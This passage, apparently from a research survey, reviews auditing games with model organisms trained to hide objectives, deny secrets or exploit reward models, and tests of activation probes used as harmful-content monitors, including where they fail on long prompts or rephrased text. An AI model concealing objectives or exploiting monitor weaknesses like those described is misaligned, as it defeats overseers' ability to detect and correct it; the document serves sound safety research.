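I is the information about Y that the tool adds to everything else the agent has. If I is 0, the tool cannot help. If I is 0.02 nats (units based on natural logarithms), the tool can add at most 10 percentage points. Real auditors may do worse with a tool because they can misread its output.

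### The hidden-objective game

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which describes a game with human auditors. The hidden objective of the model in the game was to exploit the errors of reward models, which are networks that score outputs in place of human raters during training. If a reward model wrongly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, for example, a model with this objective would add chocolate even to dishes that chocolate spoils. Marks's team also trained the model to conceal the objective.

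*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of auditors found the planted behaviour. SAEs were one of several techniques in the game, as *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes, so the number of successful teams does not show how much the SAEs added. Four teams are also too few to compare tools, and people who have learned the answer cannot play again. Later researchers therefore replaced the human auditors with language model agents, which can repeat a game many times.

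### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 behaviours. One model flatters the user, another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback. For each behaviour they made four models, combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess:

- They taught the behaviour either with example conversations or with 40,000 synthetic documents describing it.
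- For concealment, they used either supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce responses that reveal nothing, or KTO, a method that also penalizes confessions.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any of the guesses was right. There were 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

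| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion makes the model continue a text without chat formatting. User sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling makes its answer begin with chosen words. All three are black-box tools, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. The helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and collected the responses. Some of the gain may come simply from having more responses, because the 25,000-token limit excluded tool output.

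White-box tools, which use the model's internals, helped mainly on the easiest models. These models had learned their behaviour from documents and had learned to conceal it through supervised fine-tuning. On them, success averaged 46.9% across five white-box tools, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models trained with KTO, the same tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. SAEs and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into predicted tokens, gave little benefit on any type of model.

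Some tools clearly helped with particular behaviours, which the averages do not show. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 with SAEs and 14 with activation oracles. But it also succeeded in 15 audits with prefilling and a helper model, so finding the behaviour did not require access to the model's internals.

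Sheshadri and colleagues also describe a "tool-to-agent gap", where a tool produces relevant evidence but the agent does no better. For instance, SAEs found features about competitive programming in a model that cheats on coding tests by hardcoding the expected answers, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for hardcoded answers. In other cases the evidence was misleading, as when steering towards honesty made models confess to faults they didn't have. A low score in an auditing game can therefore reflect a poor tool, a poor auditor or both.

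### Models that keep secrets

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested tools on models that use a piece of information but deny having it. They trained three kinds:

- The Taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. This game first appeared in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025).
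- The Secret Side Constraint model follows an instruction written in Base64, a simple text encoding, but never reveals what it means.
- The User Gender model answers as if it knows whether the user is a man or a woman.

The auditor was a smaller language model told what kind of secret to look for. On ordinary prompts, the logit lens and SAEs improved its guesses in most settings. Cywiński and colleagues also ran the same tools on the base models, which had not learned the secrets. They found no improvement except a small one for Base64, which the base model can partly decode. This control shows that the useful information came from the training rather than the prompt.

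When prompts asked for the secret directly, prefilling and user sampling succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. White-box tools helped less, possibly because a model can refuse to answer without using the secret, which would leave little trace of it in the activations. Almost no method worked on the Taboo model with direct prompts.

An earlier draft reported much better results for white-box tools on Taboo. The training data for that version contained almost nothing except the game, which biased the model's activations towards the secret word. For the published version, Cywiński and colleagues added ten times as much unrelated chat data.

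### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Training on a single topic can make a behaviour unrealistically easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed this for 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each model and the version from before the training on 10,000 ordinary web texts. For each of the first five token positions j, they calculated the average difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer:

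δ_j = average of (h_j after training − h_j before training)

The differences revealed the planted behaviour even though the web texts had nothing to do with it. When the researchers translated the differences into tokens, 20–80% of the top tokens were relevant to the training topic, depending on the kind of organism and the base model. Adding the differences to the model's activations made it write text resembling its training data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking and steered this way answered a request for a joke with a cake recipe.

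An agent based on GPT-5 used these results to identify the general aim of the training for 91% of the organisms after at most five exchanges with the models. Without the results, it identified the aim for 39%, even with 50 exchanges. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left few or no traces.

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by shifting its activations slightly towards cakes on every input. To test this, they replaced the part of the activation along δ with its value from the original model. Predictions on the training texts got worse in all three models, while predictions on ordinary text improved in two.

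Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts greatly reduced the traces, although one model then learned the planted facts less well. Szablewski and colleagues later found that this remedy is unreliable. They used seven methods to train habits, such as preferring Italian food, into small models, and adjusted the training so that each habit appeared about equally often under every method. Adding an equal amount of unrelated data made activation oracles much less successful in two of eight comparisons, made them much more successful in two, and made no real difference in four.

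Another training method had a larger effect on detection. Szablewski and colleagues trained a "student" model on the answers of an organism built from a different base model. Activation oracles identified the habit 16.3% of the time in students, compared with 41.1% in directly trained models, even though the habits were equally strong. Whether a tool can find a habit therefore depends on how it was planted as well as how often it appears. The students may be harder to read because they learn from a model's ordinary answers instead of stylistically odd training texts.

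### Training more realistic organisms

A model can also become a poor test case because the training damages it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, proposed judging organisms by three objectives:

1. **Behaviour.** The model shows the behaviour when its trigger is present and rarely otherwise.
2. **General ability.** It keeps the base model's knowledge and quality of conversation.
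3. **Naturalness.** Its written reasoning and its activations on unrelated text resemble those of the base model.

These objectives conflict, so the researchers train the behaviour first and then move every weight part of the way back to its original value:

W = (1 − q) W_base + q W_trained

Model merging keeps a fraction q of the change that training made to each weight. If a weight was 1.0 before training and 1.5 afterwards, q = 0.8 gives 1.4. The method was tested on new model organisms based on Llama-3.1-8B, with planted medical biases towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, and giving low doses to Asian patients. In one model with the age bias, the bias was about as frequent at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but too rare at q = 0.6. Merging gave the best combined score on ability and naturalness for all three biases.

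Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, preserved medical accuracy better than supervised fine-tuning. Adding chat data made the models' written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, partly because the models copied the data's formatting. Wang, Bau and Wallace therefore advise against adding it by default, whereas Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much as possible. The two recommendations come from different cases. The medical organisms had almost no activation traces before chat data was added, while organisms trained on synthetic documents often have strong ones. It makes sense to measure the traces first and add chat data only if there are traces to reduce.

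These choices can change how well a tool appears to work. Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained 80 of the Pando models with DPO and found that the logit lens improved most on models that regained the most general ability. Across 19 organisms from Szablewski and colleagues' collection, the logit lens also revealed more about the planted habit in those that had kept more general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). Damage from training can therefore make a tool look worse than it is, just as traces of narrow training can make it look better.

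There is no simple correction for this. Among the organisms with the race bias, the Jacobian lens, a refined logit lens, revealed more of the bias in those with better medical accuracy (correlation 0.49). Among those with the gender bias, it revealed less in those that were better at conversation (−0.40). These correlations don't establish which property of the organisms affected the tool.

### Why planted and natural behaviours may differ

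Karvonen and colleagues found that activation-reading tools gave no uplift on naturally occurring behaviours, and contrasted this with "clear uplift" in auditing games. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because white-box tools clearly improved average results on only one of AuditBench's four types of model. Several things could still explain a difference.

Planted behaviours, unlike most natural ones, can show up as concepts absent from the prompt. To find a Taboo word, for example, an auditor can list the concepts that are active at the marker opening the assistant's turn but appear nowhere in the conversation.

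The tests also involve different tasks. An AuditBench auditor has to find out what the model does, whereas Karvonen and colleagues' predictor already knows the behaviour and has to judge what causes it. Pando helps to separate the effect of the task from the effect of planting the behaviour, because its rules are planted but the agent has to work out which visible facts matter. The logit lens and SAEs did not reliably help there either. Which fact was being scored explained 47% of the variance in the logit lens's scores, while whether the rule used that fact explained only 2%. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. This suggests that the kind of task matters, as well as whether the behaviour was planted.

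Finally, the tools may be inadequate for causal questions. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations alone may not contain the link between cause and behaviour, that current tools may miss it even if it is there, or that the tools may need better prompting and support. They did not test gradient-based tools, so it is unknown whether relevance patching's gains on Pando carry over to natural behaviours.

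### Checklist for a model organism

Before relying on a result from a model organism, a reviewer should check the following:

- **Behaviour:** How often does it occur with and without its trigger? If the study compares several organisms, is the behaviour equally strong in all of them?
- **Concealment:** How often does the model confess, and how often do auditors succeed with the best black-box methods and the same number of queries?
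- **Ability:** How much general knowledge, conversational quality and skill in the relevant field has the model lost?
- **Traces:** Do activation differences on unrelated text reveal the training topic? Can a judge distinguish the model's written reasoning from the base model's?
- **Side effects:** Did anyone look for behaviours that nobody meant to plant? Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their models continued past their own answers and invented the user's reply. The cause was an error in the KTO training data, so they retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.
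- **Controls:** Does the tool find nothing when applied to the base model? If the tool needs the base model for comparison, would an auditor have a suitable one in practice?
- **Variety:** Does the result hold for other behaviours, training methods and base models, including organisms trained on another model's answers?

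## Testing whether internal representations detect harmful content

A monitor checks everything people send to a model for one known kind of content, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. This is a narrower task than an auditor's, which is to discover behaviour that nobody has described. Linear probes are natural candidates for monitoring because they reuse activations the model already computes. In published tests, some probes separate harmful from harmless text almost perfectly, while others miss nearly all harmful text from a new source. Most of this difference seems to come from how researchers collected the text and ran the test.

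### How to train and test a probe

1. Define the label. State whether it applies to a prompt, a reply or a whole conversation, and what counts as harmful. A prompt can be harmful even if the model answers it, so "harmful" and "refused" are different labels.
2. Collect matched text. Harmful and harmless examples should be alike in length, format, topic and vocabulary. XSTest, a public set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?".
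3. Set at least one source aside for testing. A random split of a single dataset leaves the same accidental patterns in both halves.
4. Choose a layer and a pooling method using validation data. The model produces an activation at every token, but the monitor needs one decision. It can read the last token, average over all tokens or take the highest score.
5. Train the probe, usually by logistic regression: p(harmful) = σ(w·x + b). Here x is the activation, training sets the weights w and the offset b, and σ turns the score into a probability.
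6. Set the threshold above which the monitor flags a text, for example so that it flags 0.1% of ordinary messages.
7. Test the probe on the sources set aside, with the threshold fixed, and compare it with a text-only classifier. Report false alarms on ordinary prompts separately from those on harmless prompts that sound harmful.

A text-only classifier uses counts of words or short strings of characters and has no access to the activations. If it does as well as the probe, the probe may only be detecting vocabulary.

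### Google DeepMind's comparison of probes and SAEs

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether SAE latents help detect harmful requests. They expected a probe limited to a few meaningful latents to do better on new kinds of text than a dense probe, which can use every dimension of the activation and so might pick up accidental features of the training set.

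The researchers used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. They disguised some of the harmful prompts and made others harmless by wrapping them in a new task, such as counting the words in the text. Alarming words therefore appeared under both labels. The dataset had 4,046 training and 1,014 validation prompts.

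The shifted test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources: AdvBench (another set of harmful requests), a benchmark of prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and internal chat data. It also used new disguises and new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

The dense linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the shifted set. Probes using a single latent could not fit the training set. Probes using about 20 latents fitted it and did well on new prompts from the same sources, but they did distinctly worse than the dense probe on the shifted set, where Smith and colleagues had predicted they would do better.

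Part of the gap came from the SAEs' training data, which was originally web text formatted as prompts, not real conversations. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap to the dense probe, and training new SAEs on chat data from scratch did no better. The SAEs also lost relevant information. A dense probe applied to an SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation scored 0.048 lower on the shifted set, or 0.039 lower with a fine-tuned SAE. On the original sources, the drop was less than 0.003.

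It is unclear why the latents did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it. Or the SAEs may have missed some of the relevant directions, which is plausible because SAEs also miss directions that researchers plant in synthetic data. Finally, the latents may represent accidental features of the dataset just as well as relevant ones, so using few latents gives no protection against them.

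SAEs did help find flaws in the data. In an early version, one of the latents that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks. Alpaca contained questions, but every HarmBench prompt was an instruction, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. Smith and colleagues removed this and other differences in format before the final comparison. The dense probe's near-perfect result therefore depends partly on a check they made with SAEs.

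Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on many datasets. As Smith and colleagues summarize it, SAE probes rarely performed best. They had an advantage when many training labels were wrong, and possibly when training data was scarce. They worked best on simple concepts that matched a single latent. Kantamneni and colleagues also found dataset flaws without an SAE, by looking at the texts that scored highest on a linear probe.

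Sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes do sometimes outperform other probes. Tillman and Mossing, in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), found that SAE probes beat probes on raw activations when they took each latent's maximum across the text. Researchers at Anthropic found a similar but slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that SAE probes for personal data generalized from synthetic to real text much better than other probes, though the company was describing its own product.

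Pooling may explain some of these results. Taking the maximum across tokens helps when the evidence is scattered through a text. In the DeepMind study, this had little advantage over using only the marker that ends the user's turn, where Gemma's activations may already combine the relevant information. Kantamneni and colleagues found that pooled SAE latents could beat a dense probe on one token, but did not consistently beat an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. A fair comparison must therefore also use a good pooling method for the dense probe. The DeepMind team considered the overall evidence weak enough to scale back its research on SAEs.

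### Why some probes fail on new text

Wang, Wei and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about probes in *False Sense of Security* (September 2025). They trained probes on the last token's activation in the last layer of seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, accuracy was over 98%. They then trained on Alpaca and one of two harmful sets, and tested on three datasets not used in training. The table shows the accuracy in percent for the largest model of each family.

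| Model | Harmful training set | Same sources | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 87.6 | 21.0 | 36.2 |
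| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.8 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

The paper summarizes these falls as 15 to 99 percentage points. Across all seven models, accuracy fell by 4 to 21 points on the harmless set and by 56 to 99 points on the harmful ones, so the probes failed mainly by missing harmful prompts. Changing the threshold would probably not have been enough to fix this, because the Gemma-3-27B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged about 10% of the harmless prompts in Dolly but none of the harmful ones in HarmBench.

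Further experiments suggested what the probes had learned instead:

- A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95% accuracy on the original datasets.
- GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in the prompts but kept the grammar, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless prompts.
- When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions, the probes classified 83–100% of them correctly.
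- On XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words, the probes raised false alarms 40–80% of the time.

When asked directly whether prompts were safe, three of the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets. These models could therefore distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones, but the probes had learned to recognize phrasing and vocabulary.

The choice of training data probably explains most of the contrast with the DeepMind result. Smith and colleagues removed differences in format and put similar alarming text under both labels. Wang, Wei and colleagues paired ordinary instructions with harmful sets, at least one of which, ForbiddenQuestions, consisted of questions. A probe could separate these by whether they were instructions or questions, and would then classify HarmBench's harmful instructions as harmless. The layer and the type of classifier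 seem to matter less. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all fell to 23–46% accuracy on AdvBench, and two other types of classifier misclassified the harmless rewrites just as often.

The studies also used different metrics, accuracy and AUROC, and only accuracy depends on the threshold. DeepMind's shifted set also resembled its training set in an important way, since both mixed disguised harmful prompts with harmless tasks built around harmful text. An AUROC of 0.999 shows that the probe handled that particular shift, but does not guarantee that it would handle others.

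*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) used a stricter test, training probes on 12 of 13 datasets and testing them on the one left out. In Fomin's earlier work, leaving a dataset out in this way lowered the AUROC of such probes by 0.08 to 0.16.

They then tried to recover some of the loss by asking the model to classify the prompt, an idea that Tillman and Mossing had tested on GPT-4o. The monitor adds a short instruction after the user's message, reads the activation at the end of that instruction, and restores the model's earlier state so that the reply does not change. The average AUROC rose by 3.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 for Qwen3.5-9B, which had little room to improve. Some gains were much larger, such as Llama's rise from 81 to 91 points on HarmBench.

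The meaning of the labels made little difference to the ranking. Asking the same three models to sort prompts into "A" and "B" improved the AUROC by 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points. An irrelevant sentence about the ocean had no effect for Llama or Qwen but added 1.3 points for Gemma. Asking a model to classify prompts seems to make its activations easier to separate, whatever the criterion. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

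### Comparing probes with the words alone

In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a small non-linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B that reached an F1 of 83.5% on a public safety dataset. Two guard models, which are language models trained to screen messages, scored 77.3% and 81.9%, though they are more than 500 times larger than the probe. Khatri and colleagues trained and tested the probe on different parts of the same dataset, so the result shows only that a small classifier can do well on familiar data. They also did not report a text-only baseline, so the result does not show that the probe detects anything beyond the wording of the messages.

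Tsatsos made this comparison in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (October 2026). He trained probes on XSTest and scored them on types of prompt left out of training. He then tested them on OR-Bench, which contains harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. The last column gives the share of these harmless prompts that each probe flagged at its default probability threshold of 0.5.

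| Classifier | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | False alarms on alarming but harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | not reported |

On XSTest, where both classes contain the same alarming words, the probes clearly detect something that word counts miss. On OR-Bench, their advantage over word counts shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. They flagged 59–81% of the harmful prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so a test whose harmless examples were all ordinary text would have missed most of their false alarms. The probes partly detect whether a prompt sounds harmful. OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, so some apparent errors may be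 labelling errors.

A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19–34% of those in OR-Bench, so a developer has to reset the threshold for each new kind of traffic.

The probes' rankings changed much less when the model changed. Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to two models trained from the same base: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on a stronger model's outputs. In these two models, the direction from the average safe activation to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

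This is possible because the probe's score, w·x + b, changes only when the activations x move along w, so shifts perpendicular to w have no effect. If a rotation by an angle θ were the only change, and each class formed a round cloud of the same size, the probe would keep a share cos θ of the distance between the classes, or 87% for a rotation of 30°. On the reasoning models the probes kept 88–98%, slightly more than predicted from the angles. But at the default threshold they now flagged 38–68% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, so a probe that still ranks prompts well on a new model can need a new threshold.

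### When harmful messages are rare

False alarms matter more in deployment than in most tests, because nearly all real messages are harmless. Suppose that 100 of a million messages are harmful, and that a probe catches 90% of these and raises false alarms on 1% of the rest. It flags 90 harmful messages and 9,999 harmless ones:

share of flags that are right = 90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

When harmful messages are this rare, more than 99% of the probe's flags are wrong. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, about 99% of its flags would be right. Its AUROC would be the same in both cases, because AUROC does not depend on how common harmful messages are. For half of the flags to be right at the lower rate of harmful messages, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

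A second classifier can reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose it checks only the 10,089 flagged messages, has the same error rates as the probe, and makes its mistakes independently. It would keep 81 of the harmful messages and about 100 of the harmless ones, so 45% of the final flags would be right. The second classifier can use more compute per message than the probe because it reads only about 1% of the traffic. But if it makes the same mistakes as the probe, it will remove few of the false alarms.

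### Deployed and recent systems

Google and Anthropic have both deployed probes as part of systems with two stages. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, published in January, describe probes that look for harmful cybersecurity requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This subject is difficult because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions. To set the threshold, the researchers minimized a weighted average of the error rates e_i:

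loss = Σ w_i e_i / Σ w_i

The weight w_i is 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed harmful requests and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security. So a 1% rate of false alarms on ordinary prompts counts as much as missing 10% of harmful requests.

The biggest problem was long prompts. The long harmless test prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code, and Kramár and colleagues made the harmful ones by inserting a harmful request into similar material. If 100 harmful tokens each score +5 and 900,000 harmless ones each score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as without the request. They therefore designed a "rolling" probe that calculates a weighted average in every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest. They trained the first three classifiers in the table on short prompts only. The figures are percentages.

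| Classifier | Ordinary prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short harmful requests missed | Harmful requests in long prompts missed | Harmful conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 1.05 | 11.41 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 63.32 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 10.07 | 9.98 | 87.88 | 35.91 |
| Rolling attention probe | 0.7 | 6.71 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 26.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 0.3 | 14.09 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 13.51 |

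The averaged linear probe does only moderately worse than the others on short requests but is useless on long ones. Taking the highest score instead risks false alarms, because each extra token can trigger one. One probe that kept the highest single-token scores missed no harmful requests in long prompts but flagged 82% of the harmless ones. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but required 22 times the resources.

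The rolling probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model classifier. In the two-stage version, the probe classifies the clear cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the prompts with intermediate probe scores. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini gave a lower overall error than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) describes Anthropic's system for detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system monitors Claude's replies as well as the prompts, so it has to score each token of a reply as it appears. But each training label applies to a whole exchange. If a harmful exchange begins with an innocent greeting, ordinary training would penalize a probe for scoring the greeting as harmless.

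Anthropic's researchers solved this by weighting the loss at each token t:

weight_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s / τ)

Here z_t is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, τ controls how sharply the weights differ, and the sum runs over all scored positions s. With τ = 1, if one position scores −4 and another scores +2, the first gets only about 0.2% of the weight. The probe is therefore barely penalized for scoring the greeting as harmless, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a high weight. Averaging over 16 tokens prevents a single odd token from triggering a flag.

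The researchers trained the probe on the activations of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 and set its threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat. Testers sought harmful information in about 7,000 exchanges, and about 1.4% of their attempts succeeded. The probe did better than a small language model classifier and almost as well as a larger one based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific questions more often. Using fewer layers made the probe worse.

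Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier worked best, and much better than averaging those of the two language model classifiers. The larger classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's, which suggests that the probe's mistakes are more independent of the larger classifier's. The researchers chose the weights using the test data, but equal weights did nearly as well for the best pair.

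A probe takes far less computation than a separate language model. In the paper's example, probing every layer of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 dimensions takes about 377,000 operations per token, while running a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion.

In the final system, a probe screens all exchanges and sends suspicious ones to the combined classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the example of a million messages, this would mean about 500 false alarms instead of 9,999. The system adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the first version. Anthropic recommends testing a monitor against people who adapt their attempts to evade it before trusting its measured performance.

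*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) presented a probe for long sessions in which a model uses tools. The probe reads one layer of Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and a small memory that it updates at every token. A language model divided the training sessions into over a million passages, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled each passage separately.

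In a matched comparison, probes trained with one label per session were slightly better than probes trained with passage labels at recognizing that a session contained harm, but much worse at finding where. On requests, for example, AUROC limited to low false alarm rates was 0.641 with session labels and 0.900 with passage labels. A probe that has to interrupt harmful help and let a refusal proceed needs passage labels.

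With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages. Kimi K3, a language model asked to classify the same passages, detected 72.7%. The comparison favors the probe in some ways, because the probe also flagged more harmless passages (10.8%, compared with 7.2%) and was trained on labels based on the same policy, while Kimi K3 received only instructions. For whole sessions, the detection rates were nearly equal, at 94.1% for the probe and 92.6% for Kimi K3. On single requests from another benchmark, the probe detected 78.7% with 5.7% false alarms, while Kimi K3 detected 75.5% with 2.9%.

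The probe's detection rate depends heavily on the threshold. When Alfano and colleagues set the threshold to flag only 1% of harmless validation sessions, the probe caught 65.0% of harmful passages, down from 93.1% at a looser threshold. At the looser threshold, it flagged 5.4% of the harmless test sessions but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions from another source. The test sessions were deliberately difficult, so neither figure alone predicts the false alarm rate in a new deployment.

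Running the probe adds a small overhead. With 64 simultaneous users, a probe that shared a processor with the model reduced the model's output speed by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on an additional processor cut the loss of speed to 0.6%.

### What successful detection shows

A probe that passes these tests shows that the activations contain information about harmful content, but not that the model uses it. In the DeepMind study, a prompt kept the label "harmful" even if Gemma answered it, so the probe's success does not imply that this information leads Gemma to refuse.

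The probe may also detect something less specific than harm. Anthropic describes the activations as reflecting something like "this seems harmful", but a probe can combine the topic, the phrasing and many other properties that are more common in harmful text. Tsatsos's false alarms show how much such a mixture can differ from actual harm. A company can still use the probe as a monitor if it is right often enough on real traffic. Using it to explain the model's behaviour would also require an intervention, such as changing the activations along the probe's direction.

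## Testing whether an explanation enables steering

Steering is the most direct way to intervene on a direction in a model's activations. If the direction represents a concept, pushing the activations along it should make that concept more prominent in the model's output. A good test also measures what else the push changes, and compares its effects with those of a short instruction in the prompt.

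### How to run a steering test

The experimenter chooses a layer and a direction v of length 1, then replaces the activation h with h + αv, usually at every token. A common choice for v is the difference in means, which is the average activation on texts that contain the concept minus the average on texts that don't, rescaled to length 1. Other choices are a probe's weights, the direction an SAE latent adds when it is active, and a vector trained by gradient descent to make the desired text more probable.

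Nobody knows the right strength α in advance. If α is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model starts to repeat itself. The experimenter therefore tries a range of strengths and measures four things at each one:

1. the intended change, such as how clearly the response expresses the concept;
2. the response's fluency and its relevance to the prompt;
3. unrelated abilities, such as mathematics and general knowledge;
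4. side effects on safety, such as changes in refusals or social bias.

For any score M on which higher is better, the damage at strength α is:

ΔM(α) = M(0) − M(α)

If a model solves 70% of a set of problems without steering and 64% with it, the damage is 6 percentage points. The experimenter should choose the steering strength α on one set of prompts and report results on another, because using the same prompts for both makes the method look better than it is.

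The results also need to be compared with those from a random direction of the same size, prompting, and fine-tuning. The random direction shows how much of the effect any change of that size would cause. Prompting is the alternative that takes the least effort, and fine-tuning is the usual one when prompting fails.

### The first broad comparisons

In 2024, much of the evidence for steering consisted of striking examples, such as Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that Anthropic steered towards talking about the Golden Gate Bridge. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) measured how well interpretability tools support such interventions. Each tool translates an activation into readable features. The researchers increased the value of one feature, translated the result back into an activation, and let the model continue. With the logit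 lens, for example, they raised the score of "yoga".

They tested ten simple topics on 210 open-ended prompts, such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished", in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. An intervention succeeded if the topic's name appeared in the output. Since each tool has its own scale, they compared interventions by the relative size of the edit:

edit size = ‖h_new − h‖ / ‖h‖

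The logit lens and a refined version of it generally worked best, with the first succeeding about 50% of the time and the second about 60%, at strengths that kept the text nearly as coherent as usual. SAEs, probes and steering vectors needed much larger edits, although every probe had classified its test sentences with 100% accuracy. SAE descriptions were one source of error, since a latent labelled "references to coffee" might actually respond to beans. The measure of success favoured the two lenses, because the researchers counted words and the lenses edit the scores of words directly. Prompting still gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of the tools.

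*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 500 concepts taken from published descriptions of SAE latents. It used the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and tested two layers in each. For every concept, a language model helped produce 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without.

The benchmark has two parts. In the detection part, a method has to recognize texts that contain the concept. The test set includes texts that use related words in a different sense, so matching vocabulary is not always enough. In the steering part, the model responds to ten ordinary instructions per concept at 14 strengths. GPT-4o-mini rates each response from 0 to 2 for the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F), and the overall score is their harmonic mean:

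score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

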